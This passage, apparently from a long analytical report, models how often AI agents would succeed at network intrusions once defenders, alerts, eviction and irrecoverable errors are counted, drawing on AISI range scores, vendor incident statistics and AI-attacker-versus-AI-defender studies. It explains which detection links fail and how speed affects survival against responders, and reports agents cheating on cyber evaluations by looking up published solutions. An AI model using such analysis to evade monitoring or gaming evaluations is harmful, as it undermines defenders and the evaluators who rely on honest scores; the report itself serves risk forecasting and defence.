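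Ord's half-life is measured in the time a human would need to do the work, but a security team's chance of catching an intruder depends on how much time actually passes. Suppose that the 10-hour half-life of final errors came entirely from analysts going through alerts, and that the agent did the 20 hours of work in 4. Analysts would then have only 4 hours to find it, so it would go undetected 76% of the time and succeed 38% of the time, not 12.5%. Working faster would not reduce the risk of crashes and lockouts, which depends on what the agent does and not on how long it takes.

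Multiplying also counts some errors twice if the undefended test already included them. For example, if an agent crashes a service on a range with no defenders and nobody restarts the service, the test result already includes that failure. The second hazard should then cover only eviction and whatever else the test left out.

### Dead ends, mixed targets and harder steps

The formula s/(s + f) holds only if every try has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures, which is often not true of real retries. If an exploit fails because the administrator has already fixed the flaw, every retry will fail too. If 5% of steps are dead ends of this kind, with no other way past, an agent with s = 0.7 and f = 0.01 on all the other steps would complete 32 steps 12% of the time, compared with 64% if there were no dead ends. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied seldom recovered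 from a first mistake, so dead ends may well be common.

Differences between targets have the opposite effect. Suppose f is 0.01 for half the targets and 0.09 for the other half, an average of 0.05. With s = 0.7, an intruder succeeds against 64% of the easy targets and 2% of the hard ones, or 33% overall. Putting the average f into the formula gives only 11%. A forecaster should therefore calculate success for each type of target and then average the results.

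The same applies to agents of differing quality. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 42% over eight steps. But 0.61⁸ is 2%, so the projection presumably averages over agents or tasks of very different reliability. The paper also concludes that the hazard accelerates, contrary to Hamilton's finding. It advises companies to plan for a lower success rate than the geometric estimate.

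*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested geometric decay against 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of short tasks. Geometric decay predicts that it would complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The paper concludes that decay is faster than geometric. The average across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, less than the drop to 34% that geometric decay predicts (0.763⁴), so it hardly supports that conclusion as a general rule. Part of the gap between 50.5% and 34% comes from averaging strong and weak models together.

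The same step can be harder inside a longer task, which is more worrying for anyone who uses scores from short tests. In *Beyond pass@1*, the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The paper attributes such failures to errors that make further errors more likely, but errors from earlier subtasks can't explain a failure on the first one.

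Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. Qwen3-8B got all the steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. The effect appeared in all four experiments, each with new problems, and was larger in the one that used a second model, gpt-oss-20b. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models doing arithmetic, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about a frontier model in a network. But an intruding agent also accumulates a lot of text as it works, so an s measured in a short exercise is probably too high for the same step late in an intrusion.

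When each step has its own rates, the overall chance of success is the product of the separate values of s/(s + f). Differences between steps usually have a fairly small effect. With f = 0.01 and 32 steps, the chance is 64% if s is 0.7 at every step, and 60% if s is 0.95 at half the steps and 0.45 at the other half. The effect is much larger if nearly every try at some step fails. At s = 0.05 and f = 0.01, a single step ends one attempt in six.

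The formulas also assume a single path. Suppose an intruder has two routes to the file server, each of which works 60% of the time. If failing on one always leaves the other open, the intruder reaches the server 84% of the time. But if half of the failures on the first route lead to eviction, it can try the second in only 20% of cases. Its overall chance is then 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 72%, so the second route adds 12 percentage points instead of 24.

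### How published risk models handle the steps

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models self-spreading malware that damages data, notes that few published risk models explain how AI cyber capabilities might cause harm. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built nine such models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) divides an attack into stages from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and treats every stage it includes as necessary. It estimates each stage's chance of success given success at the stage before, then multiplies these probabilities to get the attack's overall chance of success. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also makes each step's probability conditional on completing the earlier ones.

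One of the nine models describes a gang of about ten criminals who break into a company of 75 to 250 employees, steal its files and encrypt them for ransom. The estimates here are for a gang that gets no significant help from AI, and they treat preparation before the break-in as certain to succeed.

| Stage | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
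| Execution (running the gang's code) | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining wider rights) | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery (finding machines and files) | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection (gathering the files) | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control (staying in contact) | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration (copying the files out) | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 60–90% |

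Multiplying the best estimates together gives 6.4%, compared with 0.1% for the low estimates and 43% for the high ones. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the wide range shows how little anyone knows about these rates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The calculation resembles pⁿ, but each figure is the chance of eventually getting past a whole stage, so not every error is final. The report mentions, in explaining the 50% for execution, that an attacker whose first technique fails could try another. It also doesn't count defense evasion as a separate stage, on the grounds that the other stages already include the risk of detection. Each percentage is therefore closer to s/(s + f) than to s. A forecaster who multiplied the 6.4% by a further allowance for eviction would count eviction twice. Forecasters also can't calculate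 f from these figures, because a 35% chance of failing at lateral movement could consist mostly of evictions or mostly of dead ends.

When a stage offers several techniques, the attacker can try all of them under the models' "OR" rule but only one under "CHOICE". For the two routes to the file server, "OR" gives an 84% chance of success and "CHOICE" gives 60%. Calculating the 72% in between requires an estimate of how often a failure on one route also closes the other.

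Murray and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. In their models each stage either succeeds or fails, so they can't represent a noisy action that gets the intruder in but leaves a clue that makes a later stage harder. The models also cover a single path and keep the defences fixed while the attackers' AI improves.

The lack of data on failures is harder to fix. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims can report only what they detect. The report therefore has to estimate how many attacks a gang attempts each year partly by working backwards from the number of successes, using its own assumed success rate of about 10%. This means the number of attempts can't be used as an independent check on the success rate. To estimate the gang's workload, the report also assumes that half of all attacks fail after about one day of effort, a quarter fail after five, and the remaining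 quarter take ten. These figures imply that the hazard is highest at the start, but they are the report's judgement.

SaferAI says in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its plain-language account of the method, that it has not yet compared the models with real incidents. It says its most notable simplifying assumption is that the risk factors are independent. A reader argued in the comments that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly, because a chain of narrow estimates can leave out considerations that change the answer, such as defenders improving their security as losses mount. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different attack when the question is broad.

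Narrow questions can have the same problem. Two experts may both give lateral movement a 65% chance of success, but one may be thinking of an intruder that runs out of passwords to try, and the other of an intruder that the security team removes. Asking them for s, r and f separately would show the difference.

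## How an alarm becomes lost access

A noisy action ends an attempt only if the defenders respond to it. Suppose the intruder at the pump company uses a salesman's laptop to request the list of all administrators. It loses its access only if six things happen. A machine must record the request, and a detection rule must turn the record into an alert. Somebody must read the alert and recognise an attack, though the request could also be a colleague's odd habit. They must then act, for instance by disconnecting the laptop, and remove the intruder from everything it controls before it has copied the pump designs.

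The final-error rate of a noisy action is the product of these chances, each one conditional on the links before it:

P(recorded) × P(alert) × P(read) × P(recognised) × P(acted on) × P(fully removed in time)

The table works this out for two networks. The values are illustrations, because nobody has measured all six links on the same network.

| Link | Watched network | Unwatched network |
|---|---|---|
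| A machine records the action | 95% | 50% |
| The record raises an alert | 30% | 10% |
| Somebody reads the alert | 90% | 10% |
| The reader recognises an attack | 50% | 30% |
| The defenders act | 90% | 70% |
| They fully remove the intruder in time | 70% | 30% |
| **Final-error rate of the action** | **8.1%** | **0.03%** |

No single link differs between the two networks by more than a factor of nine, but the same action is about 250 times as likely to end the intruder's access on the watched network. After twenty such actions, an intruder would still be inside the watched network 19% of the time and inside the unwatched one more than 99% of the time. Most actions are quieter than this. If one in ten were this noisy and the rest harmless, the average risk per action on the watched network would be 0.8%, close to the 1% assumed for q in the earlier calculations.

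Improving one link does little for a network whose other links are weak. If the unwatched company hired enough people to read every alert, its final-error rate would rise tenfold, but only to 0.3%.

The 19% figure is calculated as if the twenty actions were independent, but they rarely are. A laptop that keeps no logs will record none of the twenty, and an analyst who blamed the first alert on a careless salesman may do the same with the second. Both make survival more likely. But several alerts from one laptop in an hour are easier to recognise than one, which makes survival less likely. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) advises security teams to look for connections between events instead of reviewing alerts one at a time.

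### What the incident figures measure

Google's Mandiant investigates break-ins for paying clients. It reports that in the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, intruders had been in the network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities.

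Victim organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outsider in 34%, and heard from the intruder in 14%. According to a summary of the report on longform.social, intruders stayed a median of nine days when the victim detected the intrusion itself and 25 days when the news came from outside.

Most announcements from intruders are ransom demands. In ransomware cases, 44% of victims learned of the break-in from the attacker, 41% found it themselves and 15% heard from someone else. An intruder that sends a ransom note has usually finished its work, so in those cases the 14-day count ended because the attack had succeeded. Internal detection can also come too late, for example when an employee discovers the intrusion by being unable to open any files.

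The sample omits intrusions that nobody has noticed, which makes defenders look faster than they are. It also misses many intruders that a company's own software threw out in the first ten minutes, since few companies would call Mandiant about them, and this makes defenders look slower. Smaller companies, such as a 400-person pump maker, are probably underrepresented too, because they may not be able to afford an investigation.

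With those reservations, the 14-day median can serve as a half-life for detection. A 20-hour intrusion would go undetected 96% of the time, and a two-week intrusion half the time. With the 122-day median for espionage, a two-week intrusion would go undetected 92% of the time. These odds overstate the intruder's chances because they average over everything it does, including long stretches when it does nothing noticeable.

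Poor records also make it harder to remove an intruder completely. Mandiant found that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return), stayed for an average of 393 days, while a standard time to keep logs is 90 days. Investigators who arrive after a year may find the backdoor but have no record of how the intruder got in or which other machines it reached. If an intruder has three footholds and the defenders have an independent 80% chance of finding each, they find all three only 51% of the time.

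Figures on unread alerts are weaker. For its *2023 State of Threat Detection* report, Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 security analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, and the analysts said they could not deal with 67% of them. They considered 83% of alerts to be false alarms. Vectra sells detection software, so it has an interest in showing that analysts are overwhelmed. Analysts can start with the alerts that their software ranks highest, so the chance that somebody reads a serious alert is probably well above one in three, though for a minor alert it may be well below that.

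Serious intrusions often start with a minor alert. Some criminal groups specialise in gaining initial access to a network, often through something as ordinary as a fake browser update, and then hand that access to another group. The median time between first access and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. If an analyst leaves a low-priority malware alert until the afternoon, a ransomware gang may therefore already be in the network.

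CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software that monitors and protects computers, measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and their movement to another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it averaged 29 minutes. The company describes this as a 65% increase in speed, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access.

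The 29-minute figure covers only criminals who moved beyond their first machine, on networks that CrowdStrike can observe. It excludes espionage, and it excludes intruders that defenders removed from the first machine, because they have no breakout time. The figure indicates how long defenders have to confine a criminal who would otherwise break out, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

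Nearly all of this evidence concerns human intruders. Criminals and spies used AI to work faster in 2025, but Mandiant does not consider that the year when breaches were the direct result of AI (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). An agent that works through the night may have a very different breakout time and might trigger a different number of alerts per hour.

### The race after the first alarm

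Once an alarm has gone off, defenders may respond and evict the intruder before it finishes. The simplest model has a constant hazard rate for eviction, so the time until eviction is exponentially distributed. If eviction comes 24 hours after the first alarm on average, an intruder that needs another t hours finishes before eviction with probability e^(−t/24).

A 12-hour operation survives 61% of the time, but a two-week operation survives less than one time in a million. The table also shows results for a faster and a slower security team.

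| Time the intruder still needs | Eviction after 1 hour on average | After 24 hours | After 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5 hours | 0.7% | 81% | 99% |
| 12 hours | 0.0006% | 61% | 96% |
| 2 weeks | practically zero | 0.00008% | 37% |

An intruder who wants to steal one file server's contents by morning only needs to leave before somebody responds, so they can tolerate noise that would ruin a longer spying operation. A spy who wants to still be reading the company's mail next spring will lose that access if any alarm leads to a competent investigation, even one that starts a week late.

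The two-week figure assumes that someone eventually responds to every alarm. If analysts never get to two thirds of their alarms, an operation that sets off one alarm has a 67% chance of drawing no response, however long it lasts. But long operations usually set off more than one. With ten alarms, each ignored independently two thirds of the time, the chance that analysts ignore all ten is about 2%. Long operations are therefore riskier, because they give defenders more time to respond and more alarms to respond to.

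Response times also differ between companies, as final-error rates do. Suppose the 24-hour average comes from equal numbers of vigilant companies that take 4 hours and slow ones that take 44. A 12-hour operation would then survive 41% of the time, instead of 61%. A two-week operation would survive about once in 4,000 attempts, which is still negligible but about 300 times more often than the single average implies. The pump company may belong to either group depending on the day, because one of its two security staff is at their desk to see an alarm on Tuesday morning, but an alarm on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

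AI agents can already finish some intrusions quickly enough to benefit from this. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones". The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If the model had set off an alarm in the first minute of that run, against a team that takes 24 hours on average to evict an intruder, it would have finished before eviction 80% of the time. This figure is calculated rather than observed, because the simulated network had no security team.

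### Whether AI speed loosens the trade-off

Research on states' covert operations described a similar tension before AI agents were able to carry out intrusions. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations face a trade-off among speed, the intensity of their effects, and the intruder's control over the systems and what happens to them. A gain in one tends to cause losses in the other two.

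Maschmeyer reasons that an intruder working in somebody else's system needs time to find a flaw, learn how the unfamiliar network behaves and stay hidden. An intruder that hurries learns less, so it makes more mistakes and is more likely to be discovered. One that wants larger effects has to reach more machines, or more sensitive ones, where mistakes have worse consequences and staff are more alert. He examined the five major disruptive cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine up to that time and concluded that these trade-offs had limited the strategic value of all five. NotPetya, the self-spreading malware released in Ukraine in 2017, had large effects and spread within hours, but it also escaped to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

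In the terms used here, most final errors are losses of control. The 2025 figures are at least consistent with Maschmeyer's argument, since few intruders seem to get everything at once. Kutscher describes criminals who optimise for immediate impact and spies who optimise for persistence, so breakout times could fall while the median stay rose.

An AI agent should weaken part of this trade-off. In a careful operation, people spend much of their time on tasks such as reading documentation, writing code and studying search results, which an agent does faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations. An agent could in principle study a network as thoroughly as a patient human team in a tenth of the time.

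Other delays come from the victim. An intruder who needs an administrator's session has to wait until the administrator logs in, and a 15-minute lockout delays a fast intruder as long as a slow one. An intruder also cannot learn how a petrochemical plant behaves during its monthly maintenance until that maintenance takes place. A faster agent does little to shorten an operation that consists mostly of such waiting.

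An agent's speed can also shorten the defenders' response time. In the race model, only the ratio between the time the intruder needs after the first alarm and the defenders' average response time matters. Suppose human intruders need 100 hours after the first alarm to finish an operation and an agent needs 20. Against defenders who take 24 hours on average to respond, the human intruders finish 1.6% of the time and the agent 43%. But the agent takes the same number of noisy actions in a fifth of the time, so the alerts arrive closer together and may be harder to overlook. If that cut the average response time from 24 hours to just under 5, the agent's chance of finishing would fall back to 1.6%. There seem to be no published measurements of how much analysts speed up when alerts come in bursts.

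Speed also doesn't reduce the risk of crashes, and may increase it, because a faster agent has less opportunity to notice that a server is struggling before it sends the next request. The trade-off between speed and exposure probably does weaken for short thefts from ordinary companies. There is much less reason to think it weakens for operations that need precise control over unfamiliar equipment, such as Triton.

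*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This might mean that control still limits what intruders can do with faster tools. It is weak evidence, though, because if spies stay hidden for a median of 122 days, many of the intrusions that began that summer would not have been discovered by then.

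### How defenders make errors final

Defenders can remove an intruder's access sooner by letting software respond to an alert without waiting for an analyst. Automatic isolation cuts a suspicious machine off from the rest of the network, or suspends a suspicious account, within seconds or minutes. The intruder then loses a foothold, perhaps its only one, through an error that would otherwise have had no consequences on a Friday evening with no analyst on duty.

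Automated isolation adds a modest amount of protection against a slow intruder, but it may provide most of the protection against a fast one. In the watched network, a noisy action ends the attempt 8.1% of the time. If the company lets software isolate machines on the fifth of alerts it trusts most, and this removes the intruder nine times in ten, the final-error rate rises to about 12%. If an agent works so fast that analysts remove it in time in only 10% of cases instead of 70%, the rate is 1.2% without automation and 6% with it, five times as high.

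Published measurements of the effect come mostly from companies that sell automatic isolation. Microsoft, which sells it as "attack disruption", said in its 2024 Digital Defense Report that the share of ransomware attacks reaching the encryption stage had fallen about threefold in two years. Isolation may well explain some of that fall, but criminals were also turning to theft without encryption, and customers were improving their defences in other ways. The figure comes from Microsoft's customers, so it leaves out companies that run no such software, where the rate may not have fallen.

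False alarms limit how much a company can automate the isolation of suspicious computers. Suppose the pump company has 400 computers and automatically isolates any that a detection rule flags. If the rule wrongly flags one in a thousand of them each day, the company would isolate an employee's uncompromised computer about 146 times a year, or nearly three times a week. With one real intrusion a year, fewer than 1% of isolations would be justified. A stricter rule with a tenth of the false alarms would still interrupt somebody every three or four weeks, and would probably miss more intruders. The company can tolerate interrupting a salesman for twenty minutes, but isolating the server that manages every account would stop work across the whole company.

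Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, made this argument in September in its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). An intruder's tools get a clear signal when an exploit works, whereas a defensive action often has no clear sign of success. A failed defence can also take down the systems it was supposed to protect, while a failed attack may have no further effect. As Martin recounts, Chismon thinks a human therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that halts the company's computers and a botched defence that does the same, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

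The fear is reasonable. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The cause was a programming error rather than a false alarm, but it showed how much damage a mistake in defensive software can do. Chismon's post gives criteria for judging which defensive actions are safe to automate, and one is whether the action can be undone. Wiping a laptop is not easy to undo, but disconnecting one is, so a company can accept many false alarms that only disconnect laptops.

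Decoys produce fewer false alarms for each real one. A defender can plant a decoy on the network, such as an idle server, a file with a tempting name or a password that opens nothing, and set an alarm for anyone who touches it. Employees have almost no reason to touch one, so a single alert is good evidence of an intruder, though an inventory program or a curious colleague will occasionally set one off. In the chain, a decoy raises the chance of recognition, which was only 50% even on the watched network. It also makes automatic isolation less risky.

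The largest experiment on decoys is the Tularosa study, which Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021). More than 130 professional security testers spent two days attacking test networks, some of which contained decoys. The researchers told some participants that deception might be present. The effect on attackers was greatest when the network contained decoys and they had been told to expect possible deception. This result may not carry over to an AI agent, because the participants were human and worry about being deceived may have caused part of the effect.

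An agent may even be easier to catch with planted credentials. Martin reports that in most of the cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI models reached real systems during security evaluations, they got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials, which is the behaviour that planted credentials are meant to detect. Tests on defended ranges could measure whether the models would tell a planted password from a real one.

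### How noticeable AI intruders are

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027. It also thought it highly likely that by then skilled intruders would be using AI to help avoid detection.

In March 2026 the agency published a post on frontier AI and cyber defence, written with AISI. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on the post, it said that AI attack activity at that time generated noticeable security alerts, which organisations with effective monitoring could detect. The post listed this as a weakness of current models, along with losing track during long operations and uneven results between runs, but added that these weaknesses were not permanent. The strongest model then available, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 15.6 of the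 32 steps of "The Last Ones" when given extended time.

That model is long out of date. In AISI's later tests, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took over the harder network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. In a response published the same day, 1 December, the NCSC said it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, according to KBY Technologies. The agency still expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders respond in time.

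The judgement about noise therefore still broadly holds after a large jump in capability. Neither version provides much evidence of how noisy an agent would be if it were trying to avoid attention. The models had no security team to hide from on Zero Energy, and AISI says that its results do not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. A model that makes no effort to be quiet when there are no defenders might try to be quieter when there are, or might not know how.

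The NCSC considers networks that don't meet its basic security standards the most exposed. Companies that neglect updates probably neglect alerts too, so agents are most likely to get into networks where staff are least likely to respond to an alarm. Even expert staff can fail to act on an alert, as OpenAI's did in 2026. On a network with good monitoring, a forecaster can take "detectable" as grounds for high values for the first two links, recording and alerting. The other four depend on the victim's staff, and the NCSC's judgement includes no number for any of them.

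## What tests of AI agents measure and what they leave out

Tests of AI agents could supply some of the missing numbers, but most record only how far the agent got. An agent that crashes four servers along the way gets the same score as one that crashes none, provided the servers come back. To use such a score, a forecaster has to find out which errors went unpenalized in the test and then adjust for how much they would set back a real intrusion.

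### AISI's undefended ranges

"The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. On both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, and the builders have arranged the flaws so that there is a path to the end. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

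Scores rose quickly in 2026. The May results below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The July results come from AISI's comparison of open and closed models and The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | Not completed, 16 steps on average | No result given |
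| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May | 3 of 10 attempts | No result given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 (free to download) | July | Stalled around step 11 | No result given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Claude Mythos 5 | July | Nearly all steps | No result given |

By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were taking over Zero Energy, the harder network, in every completed run.

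Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes are compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 83%, and three successes with a true rate of about 11% to 60%. Some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to luck.

In July the test ranges still had no defenders or defensive software. They also still had what the AI Security Institute had described in April as "no penalties for the model for undertaking actions that would trigger security alerts", so an agent was not penalised for scanning the whole network or guessing passwords for hours.

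The scores also do not show why a run stalled. AISI notes that a model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to sustain a long plan. The model may also have broken something it needed.

### Putting the cost back

The later version of Mythos Preview completed 60% of its runs on an undefended 32-step range. On a real network, each step would also carry some risk of an irrecoverable error that the test left out. If that risk were 1% per step, the agent would avoid all such errors with probability 0.99³², or 72%, and its chance of success would fall to 43%. At 5% per step, it would fall to 12%.

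| Added final-error risk per step | Chance of avoiding one for 32 steps | A score of 30% becomes | A score of 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85% | 26% | 51% |
| 1% | 72% | 22% | 43% |
| 2% | 52% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% | 12% |

The risk in the first column is for a whole step, including every try the agent needs to complete it. If each try has a 1% risk and the agent needs an average of five tries per step, the risk per step is nearly 5%. An agent that scores 60% and usually succeeds on its first try could therefore have a 43% chance of success on a defended network, while an agent with the same score that usually succeeds on its fifth try could have a 12% chance on that network. AISI's scores do not include the number of tries.

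AISI found that recent models kept getting further as they used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and expects larger budgets to take them further still. Part of that gain probably comes from having more tries. On a defended network, each extra try is another chance to be caught, so some of the gain would disappear.

The average number of steps completed is a poor guide to the effect of irrecoverable errors, because an attacker stopped halfway to the file server has stolen nothing. If each step carried a 1% risk of ending the run, an agent that always finishes all 32 steps on an undefended network would still average 27 steps, but it would finish only 72% of runs. At a 5% risk, it would average 15 steps and finish 19% of runs.

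The correction is rough. It treats all runs alike, but successful runs probably need fewer tries than stalled ones, so the true figure may be somewhat above 43%. It also leaves out the break-in, because the ranges start after it. Murray and colleagues estimated that a criminal gang without significant AI help has a 60% chance of gaining initial access. If the agent had the same chance, its 43% would fall to 26%.

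The newest models get through all or nearly all of an undefended range, so the estimate for them depends almost entirely on the correction. Models are also close to the maximum score on AISI's separate tests of single skills. The later Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take human experts at least eight hours each, on every attempt.

### Credit for crashes and for the best of five

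Some tests reward what would be a serious error in an intrusion. In ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It can earn partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, including for making the program crash. This makes sense in a test of exploit-writing, because a crash shows that the model has found the flaw, and the program can easily be restarted. In a real intrusion, a crashed service such as the pump company's gateway might be harder to restart.

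The benchmark also gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds completely. An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts would get full credit 83% of the time. The rule suits someone who can rehearse on a copy of the target. If the first failure on the real target leads the owner to repair the flaw, the agent has only one attempt and a 30% chance of success.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long intrusion scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but that its average success rate was 59%. A forecaster should start from the 59% and then lower it to account for irrecoverable errors. The scenarios test recovery from intermediate failures, but Irregular does not report how many failures there were or which of them could have ended a real attempt.

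Agents also find answers they were not meant to have. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another test, a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents collected 19 of the 27 flags (files planted as proof of access) on a commercial practice network. The agents had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags. A real company's network has no published solution, so flags collected this way don't indicate how well agents would perform there.

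### Ranges with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report that last result in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They then tested Opus 4.6 as an attacker against AI defenders. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. On the two most realistic networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a military exercise, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords.

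| Network | Defender | Result without a defender | Result with a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | On one web server | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | Covering every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | On one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines | Covering every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines in 4 hours | 6 machines in 12 hours |
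| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4 hours | 11 machines in 5 hours |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None |

The paper's main finding is that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% seems to come from the enterprise network, where the attacker took six machines with a defender present and eleven without one. But the attacker still gained control of every account on that network, so the defender slowed the attack without stopping it. Several other results in the paper are above 55%. A single defender on the 30-machine network lost 60% to 70% of the flags, and alias2-mini lost 11 of the 13 machines the attacker had found on the enterprise network.

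Some of the zeros overstate how well the defenders did. On the 30-machine network, they blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The attacker captured nothing, but customers and staff could not have used the servers either. The scoring did not count this outage, although it would do a company much of the harm that an attack would.

In a second study, *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reused the enterprise and military networks for 20 runs of about six hours. They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. The same two models served as defenders.

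By the paper's count, the attacker won all ten enterprise runs, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. One of these wins does not meet the paper's definition, which requires control of the domain (the company's centrally managed accounts) or at least three machines. In that run the attacker took over only two firewalls. In nine of the ten military runs it took over no machines, and in the tenth it took over two after the defender's session had ended.

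### Separating hardening from detection

Defenders can harden a network, for example by changing passwords, which lowers s, the chance that a try succeeds, or creates dead ends. They can also detect and remove an intruder who is already inside, which raises f, the final-error rate. The scores above combine the effects of both, but the details of the runs suggest that most of the effect came from hardening.

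The defenders detected the attacker in seven of the ten enterprise runs, between 8 minutes and about two hours after its first action. In the run with the fastest detection, the attacker took over all 12 machines, including the defender's own. In a run where the defender never detected the attacker, the attacker controlled the whole domain within 84 minutes. Early detection therefore did not predict a better result for the defender.

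These networks recorded the noisy actions, raised alerts and had a defender reading them. The last of the six links between a noisy action and lost access, complete removal of the attacker, failed. One defender removed the attacker from a mail server, but the attacker finished that run in control of four machines. None of the seven detections led to a win for the defender. With so few runs, the true chance that a detection by such a defender ends an attempt could still be as high as 35%.

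Changing passwords seems to have mattered more. The two Opus 4.6 defenders that limited the attacker to two and three machines had changed the domain's passwords before the attacker arrived. Balassone and colleagues conclude that changing the default passwords on security software was the most effective defensive action in all 20 runs. The comparison was not controlled, because nobody randomly assigned defenders to change passwords, and the attackers imitated different groups.

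The military runs reflect the network's hardening even more, and they provide almost no evidence about errors an attacker cannot recover from. That network keeps its sections strictly apart, and its passwords were not on the usual guessing lists. In the first study, the defending agent, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the company's firewalls and monitored the wrong part of the network. It never detected the attacker, but the attacker still took over nothing. A forecaster should not count these ten runs as ten evictions, because the attacker never gained a foothold that it could lose.

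Only one run shows a defender going through the whole sequence. On the military network, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it at the edge of the network 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for six more hours without success. The run does not show a defender removing an established intruder.

### Noise and crashes on the defended ranges

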